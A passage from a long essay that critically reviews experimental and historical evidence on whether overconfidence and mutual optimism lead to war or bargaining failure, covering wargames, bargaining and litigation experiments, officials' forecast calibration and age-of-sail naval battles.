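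Later work gives little reason to lean on the finger measure. Hilgard et al. (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, built two versions of one video game, in which participants either killed invading aliens or sent lost ones home, and found no effect of the finger ratio on aggressive behaviour. A laboratory study of confidence even points the other way from the testosterone hypothesis. In *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure*, men with higher exposure before birth were less likely to be overconfident. (Overconfidence was expensive in that experiment: people who set their expectations below their potential earned eight or nine pounds more on average than overconfident people did.)

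Narcissism is a more serious complication. Among the men in the finger study, McIntyre and colleagues found that high narcissism went with more than ten times the odds of attacking. If a man low in narcissism has a 10% chance of attacking, his odds are 1 to 9. Ten times those odds is 10 to 9, or a chance of about 53%. This is a very large difference, but with so few attackers in the sample, the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

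A narcissist has an inflated sense of his own importance, so he will probably rank himself high. He may also attack for reasons unrelated to his forecast. A meta-analysis of 437 studies and 123,043 participants, reported by SciTechDaily, linked narcissism to every form of aggression measured and described entitlement as the core of the trait. PsyPost's *Narcissistic individuals have thin skins and are especially aggressive when provoked* (2021), on the same study, adds that narcissists are aggressive even when nobody has provoked them, and that this is true of both sexes.

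Narcissism could therefore explain why players who ranked themselves higher attacked more, even if overconfidence caused none of the wars. A man who feels entitled to the diamonds may refuse an even split whatever his odds of winning, so correcting his estimate of those odds might not make him settle.

*Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation study, defines an aggressive side as one that is willing to attack whether or not it expects to win, and an overconfident side as one that attacks only when it believes it will win. The self-rankings in the diamond game do not show which description fits the 47 attackers. A researcher could compare players with similar narcissism scores to see whether the more confident ones still attack more. This would not remove all of narcissism's influence, because a questionnaire measures the trait imperfectly.

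### Confidence in a chosen policy

In *Dead Certain*, participants did not compete. Johnson and colleagues recruited 130 men, mostly students, at the University of California at Santa Barbara in May 2007 and asked each to imagine that he was president of the United States in three crises. In one, hijackers had forced an airliner with mostly Israeli passengers to land in Saudi Arabia. In another, the Taliban were threatening to retake Kabul. In the third, a new socialist leader in Latin America had nationalised American companies, and a friendly general was ready to overthrow him. The men read a one-page description of each crisis and were told that there was no right answer.

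The three options in each crisis amounted to giving way, negotiating or using force. In the Latin American case, a student could let the nationalisation stand and cut diplomatic ties, negotiate compensation for the companies, or have American special forces and the CIA help with a coup. He then rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. The researchers scored the options 1, 2 and 3 in order of aggressiveness and added up the scores over the three crises.

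The last column shows Kendall's tau, a correlation between confidence and aggressiveness that ranges from −1 to 1 and would be zero if the two were unrelated.

| Crisis | Gave way | Negotiated | Used force | Link between confidence and aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner | 11.5% | 46.9% | 41.5% | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Taliban advance | 10.0% | 46.9% | 43.1% | 0.17 |
| Latin American coup | 9.3% | 73.6% | 17.1% | 0.18 |
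| All three | 10.3% | 55.8% | 33.9% | 0.19 |

Over all three crises, the more confident students chose more aggressive policies, though the link was modest (tau = 0.19, p = 0.006). If you picked two students who differed in both confidence and aggressiveness, the more confident one would be more aggressive roughly three times in five. Students' general optimism, which the researchers measured with a personality questionnaire, had no significant relation to their aggressiveness.

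Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured confidence, not overconfidence. The hijacking scenario has no ending, so nobody can know whether a rescue would have worked, and a student who gives it 8 out of 10 may be right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is more likely at the high end of the scale, which is plausible but does not identify anyone as overconfident. Only the Taliban scenario contains anything like a forecast. It describes American military planners as pessimistic, with a slim hope of success if the United States acts quickly to block the mountain passes. A student who chose to bomb the passes and circled 8 would be contradicting the only expert opinion he had, which would suggest overconfidence but not prove it, since the planners could be wrong.

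Each student rated the option they chose, whether force or talks, so the rating is not a win estimate either. Suppose two students both think that a raid on the airliner has a 60% chance of success and that talks have a 50% chance. One orders the raid and circles 6. The other worries more about the hostages, opens talks and circles 5. The attacker looks more confident, although the two agree about the odds and differ only in how much they care about the hostages.

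Correct beliefs could produce the same pattern. If force has greater drawbacks than talks, a sensible person will use it only when it is much more likely than talks to work. Suppose success earns 100 points, but choosing talks deducts 10 and choosing an attack deducts 40, whatever the outcome. Someone who gives talks a 50% chance of success should attack only if they give the attack more than an 80% chance. Attackers will then report higher confidence than negotiators even if everyone's estimates are accurate.

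Johnson and colleagues reject this explanation for three reasons. First, giving way or negotiating may have indirect consequences as bad as those of fighting. Second, the explanation does not account for Republicans being more confident than Democrats. Third, in all but one comparison, Republicans were more confident than Democrats who had chosen the same policy in the same crisis, although none of these differences was significant by itself.

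I don't find these replies convincing. The first fits poorly with the design, because the researchers wrote the military options as risky and potentially very costly so that students would not choose them lightly. The other two suggest that party affects confidence, but cost can affect it too.

Another difficulty is that each student rated his policy just after choosing it. People tend to become more confident in decisions they have already made, which psychologists explain by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with what one has done. If that happened here, the choice to attack would be causing the confidence. Johnson and colleagues answer that dissonance should raise confidence in any decision, aggressive or peaceful. This assumes that all decisions need equal justification, but a student who has just ordered the heaviest bombing on offer has more to justify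 than one who has proposed a ceasefire, and may need to believe more firmly that it will work. Asking for the ratings before the choice would have avoided much of this problem. The diamond game did better because its players forecast their rank before they played.

Politics complicates this result, as sex did the earlier one. Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats. Within each party, the link between confidence and aggressiveness nearly vanished, with a tau of 0.04 among the 19 Republicans and 0.05 among the 55 Democrats. It was strong only among the 33 independents, at 0.33. Political ideology predicted aggressiveness better than confidence did, with a tau of 0.31. In a statistical model that included both, confidence still predicted aggressiveness, and its estimated effect shrank only a little. With party in place of ideology, the estimate was about the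 same size but no longer statistically significant, in a sample of just 67. Politics may therefore not explain the whole link, but the evidence that confidence predicts aggressiveness independently of politics is weak.

Johnson and colleagues also asked the students, for another purpose, whether sending about 20,000 more American troops to Iraq, the "surge" of 2007, would improve security and reduce killings. This question comes closer to a win estimate, and all the students were judging the same military operation, whichever policies they had chosen in the imaginary crises. The 31 who expected the surge to work had chosen significantly more aggressive policies than the roughly 70 who did not. This fits the idea that people who think force works are readier to use it. But party loyalty would also produce this result, since the surge was a Republican president's policy and the students answered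 during an election campaign.

None of the 130 students in *Dead Certain* had an opponent who could make or refuse an offer. The study is therefore, at best, about how one leader comes to favour force, which is half of what mutual optimism requires.

### No replications so far

No direct replication of the diamond game or of *Dead Certain* appears to have been published by December 2026. The wider experimental literature is also small. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* (2020) reports only one earlier experiment on how information about fighting ability affects fighting among people. That count omits McDermott and Cowden's work, which varied what players knew about each other's forces, but including it still leaves very few experiments.

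A larger sample would settle whether the 2006 link is more than chance, but not what causes it, because confident players may also differ from others in sex, personality and political views. To separate the effect of confidence from the effects of these traits, an experimenter has to raise or lower players' confidence at random, as some bargaining experiments have done.

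## Bargaining experiments: what happens when confidence is changed or the odds are known?

Unlike the wargames, an experiment that raises some players' confidence at random compares groups with roughly the same mix of men, narcissists and Republicans. A large difference in how often they reach a deal must then come from the treatment. (An experimenter can treat a language model in the same way, by changing how its instructions describe its strength.)

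However, random assignment doesn't show how the treatment worked. To test mutual optimism, an experimenter has to change what players expect to get if the talks fail. Some experiments on confidence instead change players' beliefs about who did better on a quiz, and pay both players nothing if they can't agree.

### An easy quiz and a hard quiz

Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, used Moore and Healy's finding that a quiz's difficulty affects how people rank themselves. They gave 190 people in Lausanne, mostly students, a 46-question general knowledge quiz. Half took an easy version and averaged 30.7 correct answers, and half took a hard version and averaged 8.4. In groups of 24, the easy-quiz takers ranked themselves about two places too high, and the hard-quiz takers ranked themselves about one and a half places too low.

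Only one of the 94 people who took the easy quiz ranked themselves in the bottom quarter of their group. Of the 27 who ranked themselves in the third quarter, 8 belonged there and 14 belonged in the bottom quarter. These results are hard to reconcile with Benoît and Dubra's account of how rational people could rate themselves so highly.

The experimenters then paired the players at random. Pairs whose average rank was good had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and the other pairs had 20. Each player estimated both partners' ranks, learned which of the two had done better, and wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair division. The two then had ten minutes to exchange proposals by computer. If they didn't agree, neither received any of the money.

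| Quiz | Prize in francs | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| Easy | 39 | 22 | 0 |
| Hard | 20 | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Hard | 39 | 28 | 1 (4%) |

Overall, seven pairs (15%) failed to settle after the easy quiz and two (4%) after the hard one. If the quiz made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.076). If two of the seven pairs had settled in the last minute, little of the gap would remain. Everyone in a session also seems to have taken the same quiz, in which case the experiment randomized eight sessions rather than 190 people.

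The high failure rate among pairs with the easy quiz and the small prize has stronger statistical support. But pairs got the small prize because they had done badly, not by random assignment, and Colzani and Santos-Pinto's five hypotheses are about the quiz rather than the size of the prize.

It is also unclear why overconfidence would stop these pairs from agreeing. Both players knew they would get nothing if they failed to agree, so the bargaining range was the entire prize, whatever they believed about their ranks. A player who cared only about money would take any share over nothing, even if he was certain that he had come first in the quiz. Each pair also knew which partner had done better, so they could only disagree about how much better.

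The overconfident players may have refused deals because they felt entitled to more. After the easy quiz, the shares that two partners considered fair for themselves added up to 116% of the prize on average, compared with 108% after the hard quiz. But the total was almost the same for small prizes (115%) as for large ones (116%). Opening demands were further apart when the prize was large, yet all the pairs with a large prize settled, most of them on an equal split.

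Colzani and Santos-Pinto suggest an explanation from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who assume that people value a high opinion of themselves and will give up money to keep it. A small prize is a sign that at least one partner did badly. Accepting the smaller share is like admitting to being that partner, while refusing it costs only a few francs. A large prize is less of a sign that someone did badly, and refusing a share of it costs more. If this is right, bargaining failed because players were protecting their self-image, not because they misjudged what fighting would bring or wanted to hurt the other player. The failures would also be a poor guide to war, where the stakes are high.

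The players' concessions don't settle the question. Players who took the easy quiz and bargained over the small prize gave up the least from their opening demands, an average of 6% of the prize, but this figure counts the 14 people whose pairs failed to agree as having conceded nothing. Without them, the average is 8% or 9%, about the same as after the hard quiz.

The easy quiz may also have changed more than the players' rankings of themselves. Someone who has just answered 30 questions correctly may feel that he has earned good money and be annoyed to see only 20 francs, whether or not he thinks he beat anyone. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same quiz and change only how well they believe they did compared with the others.

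### When intransigence pays

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative success*, paired 298 people in France who had scored about equally well on a first quiz, then gave everyone a second quiz with 30 questions. Each player then saw a ball that a computer had drawn from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 green balls and 5 red ones if the player had beaten their partner, and the reverse if not.

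A green ball was therefore good news that could be wrong. Someone who had put their chance of having beaten their partner at 50% should raise that estimate to 75% after seeing one. If both partners start at 50% and see green, their estimates add up to 150%, although both have reasoned correctly. In this sense the experiment is about private information rather than bias, and Soldà and colleagues prefer the terms high and low confidence.

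The experimenters divided each pair's prize into shares of 70% and 30%, and both partners said which they wanted. If both claimed the larger share, they had three minutes to argue, and then the prize shrank to nothing over 30 seconds unless one of them gave in. About 15% of pairs lost everything.

| Own ball | Partner's ball | Average payoff, as a share of the original prize | Average share of what was left |
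|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 27% | 50% |
| Green | Red | 44% | 55% |
| Red | Green | 36% | 45% |
| Red | Red | 39% | 50% |

Pairs with two green balls, in which both partners were confident, lost 46% of their prize, while pairs with two red balls lost 22% and mixed pairs lost 20%. Only 23 pairs had two green balls, so the figures are rough. But among players who had performed equally well relative to their partners, chance alone decided who saw green, so personality cannot explain the pattern. Soldà and colleagues estimate that each 10-point rise in two partners' combined confidence cost them about 4% of the original prize.

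Confidence raised a player's earnings from 39% to 44% of the prize when the partner was unconfident, but lowered them from 36% to 27% when the partner was confident. A player who only wanted to do better than the partner, like one competing for the winner's bonus in the diamond game, would gain from confidence with either kind of partner.

The players' beliefs about the quiz again had no bearing on what they would get if the talks failed. Confident players were more likely to write that they deserved the larger share, which suggests entitlement, and more likely to write that they wouldn't back down. They may also have expected their partner to give in. Seeing a green ball makes it more likely that the partner saw a red one. For someone who started at 50%, the chance is 62.5%. If people with red balls tend to give in, it makes sense to hold out. Two players who each expect the other to yield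 first are closer to mutual optimism than two players who each feel underpaid, but the experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

### Litigants who read the same evidence

When two parties to a lawsuit fail to settle, a court decides, so each side's forecast of the verdict affects what settlement it should accept. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed experiments they had run with coauthors on these forecasts.

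In these experiments, two players act as plaintiff and defendant in a case where a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both read the same 27 pages of case materials, and each knows the other has read them. If they don't settle within 30 minutes, the defendant pays the award that a judge chose after reading the same pages. Before negotiating, each player privately predicts the award and is rewarded for coming close. On average, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'.

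Private information can't explain this gap, because neither side had any. Differences in how individuals read the case wouldn't explain it either, since the plaintiff was chosen at random.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two coauthors told some players whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the case, and told the others only afterward. The players who knew beforehand settled less often. Both groups had the same incentives when they negotiated, so the difference came from how they had read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people give more weight to information that favors their own side. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction.

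In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same case and charged each side $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. In about half the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
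| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the list, and one did with it. Across both groups, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $41,800 in the pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 in those that settled.

As in the bargaining model, a settlement can suit both sides as long as the gap between their predictions is smaller than the legal fees they would save. At the start, failing to settle would cost the two sides at least $50,000 in combined fees, so even a gap of $41,800 left some room for a deal. But the sides paid fees with each round of talks and could not recover them by settling later. Each round therefore left less to save, and by the end even a small gap could rule out a deal.

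This is the best experimental evidence that unrealistic forecasts can prevent a settlement. It is not conclusive, because listing weaknesses may have done more than correct the forecasts. Students in a negotiation class might have taken the exercise as a hint to compromise. Babcock and colleagues also found that among pairs who had made the lists, the gap between predictions was no longer related to how long they took to settle. If the lists had worked only by narrowing the gap, the remaining gaps should still have affected settlement time.

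Partisanship affects the players' ideas of fairness as well as their forecasts, which further complicates the picture. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) simulated a labor dispute in which failing to settle led to a strike that hurt both parties. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased. A plaintiff who rejects $30,000 may expect the judge to award more, or may simply think the offer is unfair.

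Telling people about the bias did not help. Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier work, disputants who had learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Legal training does not appear to remove the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research showing that lawyers and law students are, on average, overconfident when they represent a side.

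### Correcting people's views of themselves and others

People may expect too much from a dispute because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the other side. *Overestimate yourself or underestimate others?* (Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud, 2020) used a game to separate these errors. In each round, the participant judged five times which way a striped pattern had turned. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time. The partner was an equally accurate computer whose claims were copied from earlier human players.

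Each participant learned how many answers the pair had got right in total, but not how many each partner had contributed, and then claimed a percentage of the earnings. If the two claims added up to 100% or less, the partners split the earnings in proportion to their claims. Otherwise, each got what they had actually earned, minus a fee of 50 points. Anyone who overrated their own contribution therefore overrated what they would get from a disagreement, just as an overconfident state overrates what it would get from a war.

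Participants overrated themselves and, to a lesser extent, underrated their partners. On average, they believed they had contributed about 54.5% of the total, when they had actually contributed about 50%. Two such people would together claim 109% of the credit. If they had seven correct answers, worth 700 points, the two fees would come to 14% of the prize. This is more than the 9% excess in their claims, so there would still be a split that both preferred to a disagreement.

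Even so, participants failed to agree 51% of the time. Cavalan and colleagues calculated that unbiased players who made the best possible claims would still fail 31% of the time, because they wouldn't know what their partner had contributed or would claim. More biased participants disagreed more often. But by the paper's estimates, removing the average amount of both biases would lower the failure rate by only three or four percentage points. Errors in measuring the biases probably make that figure too low. Even if the true figure were twice as high, most of the 20-point gap would have other causes, such as poor judgment about how much to claim.

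Halfway through the experiment, participants answered questions about their play so far and then saw the correct answers. Some estimated how much they had contributed, and their average estimate was 61%. Others estimated how often they had claimed more than they had contributed, or how often their confidence had exceeded their performance. One group answered all three questions, and a comparison group estimated only the size of their past claims.

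Disagreement fell by 5.6 points in the comparison group. Only the group that answered all three questions did significantly better, with a further drop of 8.2 points. Its members' confidence in themselves fell no more than the comparison group's, but they came to think better of their partner, which accounted for about 30% of the extra improvement. The feedback may also have worked more directly, by showing people that they had been claiming too much. The benefit appeared only among women, but each group had only about 20 men and 20 women, so that result needs repeating.

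### When both sides know the odds

People sometimes fight even when both sides know the odds. In an experiment at the University of Virginia, 144 students bargained over $10 in pairs that changed every round. Both players knew the exact chance that each would win a fight, but about a quarter of their encounters still ended in a fight.

The first player demanded a share of the $10. The second could accept or make a counteroffer, which reduced the prize to $9. The first player could then accept the counteroffer or fight. In a fight, a ten-sided die decided who took the $9, and each side paid $2. The first player's chance of winning was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

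If the first player's chance of winning was 60%, a fight was worth 0.6 × 9 − 2 = $3.40 to the first player and $1.60 to the second, or $5 in total. Any counteroffer that left the first player with $4 to $7 would have been better for both than fighting. The two players' chances of winning always added up to 100%, so mutual optimism can't explain why they fought.

Error may explain many of the fights. The researchers fitted a model in which players usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the amount of error they estimated for the last five rounds, a player would refuse a deal worth $1 more than fighting about a quarter of the time, and a deal worth $2 more about one time in ten. The model predicted fights in 18% of encounters in those rounds, compared with an actual rate of 22%, and in 21% of encounters in the first five rounds, compared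 with an actual rate close to 30%.

Some players may also have enjoyed the gamble, or enjoyed punishing an opponent for rejecting their offer. The researchers added a reward for fighting to the model and estimated it at about a dollar, though they called this addition ad hoc. The reward is a hostile preference to the extent that it reflects pleasure in the opponent's loss.

The rate of fighting hardly depended on how evenly matched the players were. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) found the same when players responded to a settlement proposed from outside, but unequal strength made conflict more likely when players made their own demands. The rules of bargaining can therefore affect how often people fight even when nobody is mistaken about the odds.

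Thus, the fact that a quarter of pairs fight in a wargame is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. The experimenter needs to know how many would have fought if they had known the odds. A direct test of mutual optimism could modify the Virginia game by inflating randomly chosen players' estimates of their chance of winning, without changing the true odds. Any extra fighting could then be attributed to the inflated estimates.

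Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) may look like evidence against explanations of this kind. Two players bargained over 10 points, and the player making demands, country A, was about to become stronger. Some players knew what a war would cost their opponent and others did not. Private information made no significant difference to how often they fought when power was shifting in this way.

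But players in this game could not overrate their own strength or chance of winning, because a war divided the prize in fixed proportions that both players knew. The split was five points each if war broke out at once, and seven for country A and three for country B if it came later. The only unknown was how many points the opponent would lose by fighting, which could be anything from 0 to 4, so a player could still hope that war would hurt the other side badly.

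The game was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of private information about costs, because self-interested players would have fought equally often with and without it in both versions. In one version, A could raise its demand after becoming stronger. B therefore did best to attack immediately, whether or not the costs were public, because an early war gave it 5 − 2 = 3 points and it could expect less later. In the other version, the computer held A to its first demand. If A did not know B's cost, it did best to ask for 6 or 7 points, accepting an apparent 20% or 40% risk of war. But every player's cost was actually 2 points, so B could get only 3 points by fighting and had no reason to refuse the 3 or 4 on offer.

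## Officials and past wars: is the bias found among those who decide?

Most participants in the wargames and bargaining experiments were students playing for small sums. Officials who plan wars or advise on them have more experience and much more to lose by being wrong, so they might judge their chances better. This is hard to check, because officials rarely put numbers on their judgements and governments often keep the most important judgements secret.

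### Quick judgements by 1,894 officials

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 national security officials between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at one of four military education programs. About three quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. One statement, for example, was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A small share were forecasts, such as that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

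Friedman plotted the answers as a calibration curve, which shows how often statements were true at each probability the officials gave. Perfect calibration would produce a diagonal line, but the officials' curve was much flatter. Statements that they gave a 90% chance were true only 57 or 58% of the time (the article gives both figures), and statements that they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups that took the survey were overconfident.

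They did no better than the general public. Friedman compares them with 775 people who took the same survey as one of the groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. He also compares them with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, although those volunteers answered different questions.

| Stated chance | True, officials | True, Mechanical Turk | True, Good Judgment Project |
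|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Friedman measured each person's accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a statement a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 57% of such statements are true, the average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.35. The officials would have done better by answering 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25.

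The average official scored 0.280, and 68% scored worse than 0.25. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge, and 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer closer to 50%.

This is overprecision, which can make officials too sure of defeat as well as of victory. Friedman links mutual optimism to a second bias, towards false positives. Officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were judging. He tested for this by giving some officials a question and others its reverse. For example, some estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions their sum averaged 110%.

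Suppose two governments each ask their advisers, "What are the chances that we would win?" A bias of this size could make the two answers add up to 110% even if no adviser favoured their own country. In the bargaining model, that would rule out a deal only if the two sides' combined costs of war were less than 10% of the value of the stakes. The same bias would make the advisers too pessimistic if the question were "What are the chances that we would lose?" Friedman recommends that officials weigh several possible outcomes at once instead of judging one statement.

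He also found that a short lesson helped. A random subset of officials first spent an average of two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. The lesson included a calibration curve and the advice that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials, and 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

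In the lawsuit experiments, by contrast, telling disputants about their bias did not help. The disputants had a case to defend, whereas few officials had any stake in whether ISIS had killed more people than Boko Haram. A general judging his own war plan is more like a disputant, so two minutes of reading may do little to reduce his bias.

Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. He argues that first impressions still matter because they influence later analysis, and because leaders sometimes do little analysis. His example is the George W. Bush administration, which made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. This is a reasonable defence of studying quick judgements, but the officials mostly answered questions about general facts, and they were not estimating their chances of winning during a crisis. The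 survey shows that officials are overconfident in general, but it did not test whether they also overrate their own side.

### Forecasts made on the job

Officials whose job is forecasting can look very different. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In one, an analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts wrote for senior officials, and the internal versions of their reports gave the probabilities as numbers.

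The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were also underconfident, since events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for example by raising 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, corrected most of the error.

The average score can't be compared directly with that of Friedman's officials, because the questions were different and many of the Canadian ones may have been easier. Easy questions can make people underrate themselves, as they did in Moore and Healy's quizzes. But they don't seem to explain the Canadian result, because the analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that experts rated as harder. They were also more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more for policy.

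Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Managers reviewed every forecast, often after the analyst had consulted other experts, so most were group efforts. Some forecasts were too vague to score, but counting the ambiguous outcomes as partly right raised the average Brier score only to 0.090.

Friedman reviews two smaller studies of American intelligence. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation and found them quite overconfident at first, but they improved over the years. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. It is hard to know which pattern is typical because most intelligence organisations don't keep track of their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence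 forecasts*).

These results suggest that time, review and accountability can remove overconfidence, although no study has given officials the same questions with and without these conditions. The results are weaker evidence about the people who start wars. The Canadian analysts judged what other countries would do and did not choose or defend policies, and a leader who receives a cautious forecast can still trust his own instincts.

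### Why a list of wars is not enough

Historians have used letters, speeches and minutes to try to work out what leaders expected. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera wrote in *Causes of War* (1999) that false optimism about relative power had come before every major war since 1740.

Even if this is true, it doesn't show that optimism caused the wars. Suppose 20 of 100 serious crises ended in war, and leaders were too optimistic before all 20. If they were also too optimistic in 8 of the 80 crises that ended peacefully, then war followed 20 of the 28 cases of optimism and none of the other 72 crises, which would be strong evidence that optimism was a cause. But if they were too optimistic in all 80 peaceful crises, optimism wouldn't help explain which crises led to war. Studying only the wars can't distinguish these two cases, because leaders were too optimistic before all 20 wars in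 both.

So a historian also needs to know what leaders believed in crises that ended peacefully. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, notes that archives usually contain much less about these crises. Even for wars, it is hard to establish what leaders believed. He writes that after almost a century of research, historians still disagreed about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. Leaders also have reasons to sound more confident in public than they are.

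Confidence may also come too late to explain the decision to fight. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), Dominic Johnson, who led the diamond game study, and Dominic Tierney draw on psychological research showing that people weigh their options fairly evenly while they are still choosing. Once they have decided, they concentrate on carrying out the decision and become more confident that it will succeed. Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders go through the same change when they come to believe that war is imminent. Their main example is the outbreak of the First World War.

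If they are right, some of the optimism that historians find just before wars results from the decision to fight. The same problem arises in *Dead Certain*, because the students rated their policies just after choosing them. Overconfidence that follows the decision could still do harm by leading to riskier war plans or making leaders dismiss a late offer of peace.

The two explanations differ on timing. If optimism causes leaders to turn down settlements, they should already be optimistic when they turn them down. If the decision causes the optimism, their confidence should rise after they conclude that war is coming, even if they have learned nothing new about the enemy. A list of wars that began with optimism can't distinguish the two explanations, but dated records of what leaders thought could help.

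### Secret allies

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied secret alliances, which should make two states' estimates of winning diverge. This meant they didn't have to measure leaders' beliefs directly. Suppose two states would be evenly matched on their own, but one has a secret ally that raises its chance of winning to 70%. Its opponent doesn't know this and still puts its own chance at 50%. The two estimates then add up to 120%, even though neither side has reasoned badly.

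Bas and Schub found that secret alliances were associated with a higher risk of conflict. Their study compares states with secret allies to states without them, which makes it better evidence than a list of wars. But as Lindsey points out, states may sign secret alliances because they already plan to fight. A similar study by Brian Lai, which found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised in secret, has the same weakness.

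Lindsey adds that these studies can't separate justified optimism from bias. The state without the ally overrates its chances because it lacks information, but the state with the ally might also overrate how much the ally will help.

Other researchers have studied uncertainty instead of optimism, with conflicting results. William Reed assumed that states of similar strength are more uncertain about who would win, and found that uncertainty was associated with more war. In an earlier study, Bas and Schub used a measure based on the global balance of power and found that uncertainty was associated with less war. Neither result is much evidence about mutual optimism, because states can be uncertain without being optimistic.

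### Fleets that could sail away

Lindsey studied naval battles in the age of sail, where the results could reveal something about the beliefs that led to the fighting. An admiral who didn't like his chances could usually sail away, losing little, though the wind made chases unpredictable and his enemy might catch him. Admirals had good reason to avoid bad fights, because refusing one rarely harmed a career and losing a battle could lead to a court martial.

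Each admiral could roughly see how many ships and guns the enemy had, but he knew more about the real strength of his own fleet. Suppose one fleet looks worth 60 and the other 40. Ignoring the costs of battle and retreat, the first admiral will fight if his fleet is really worth more than 40, and the second if his is really worth more than 60. In Lindsey's model, the first will choose to fight about half the time and the second about a fifth of the time. But when the second does fight, his fleet is much stronger than it looks. Among fleets whose admirals choose to fight, the average real strength is 100 on both sides, so the number of guns should not predict who wins when both sides chose to fight.

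Numerical advantage should predict the winner when one side had no choice about fighting. In 1690, for example, the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships and wanted to avoid a French fleet of 75. The Queen ordered him to fight, and he lost badly.

Lindsey collected 92 British battles with at least four ships on each side. In 34, both sides chose to fight. In 20, one side fled and the other caught it. In the remaining 38, at least one side was guarding a convoy, trapped or under orders to fight.

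When only one side had wanted or been free to choose the battle, that side usually won, capturing or sinking about five more ships than it lost. In these battles, an extra 10 percentage points of the total firepower went with taking about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships, compared with only about one point more when both sides had chosen to fight. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) quotes the abstract of the later published article, which reports the same pattern for British squadron battles from 1650 to 1833.

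Lindsey concludes that the admirals' optimism was mostly rational, because they often won when they chose to fight, and those who chose to fight while outgunned did not usually lose. Unlike Friedman's officials, the admirals were judging their own chances in a fight that could kill them.

However, this evidence is weaker than it first looks, because only 34 of the battles were chosen by both sides. The one-point figure is therefore very rough, and the data are compatible with a true value as high as nine points. In two of Lindsey's other analyses, the difference between the two kinds of battle was not statistically significant. A simpler explanation may also be that a fleet that is free to leave before a battle can often break off during it, so neither side loses many ships, however many guns it has. In about a third of all 92 battles, the two sides lost the same number of ships.

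The test would also miss a moderate bias. If every admiral overrated his fleet by the same amount, there would be more battles, but in the model guns would still not predict who won when both sides chose to fight. The results are therefore evidence against serious delusion, but they don't show how much of the fighting milder overconfidence caused.

### When one side is much stronger

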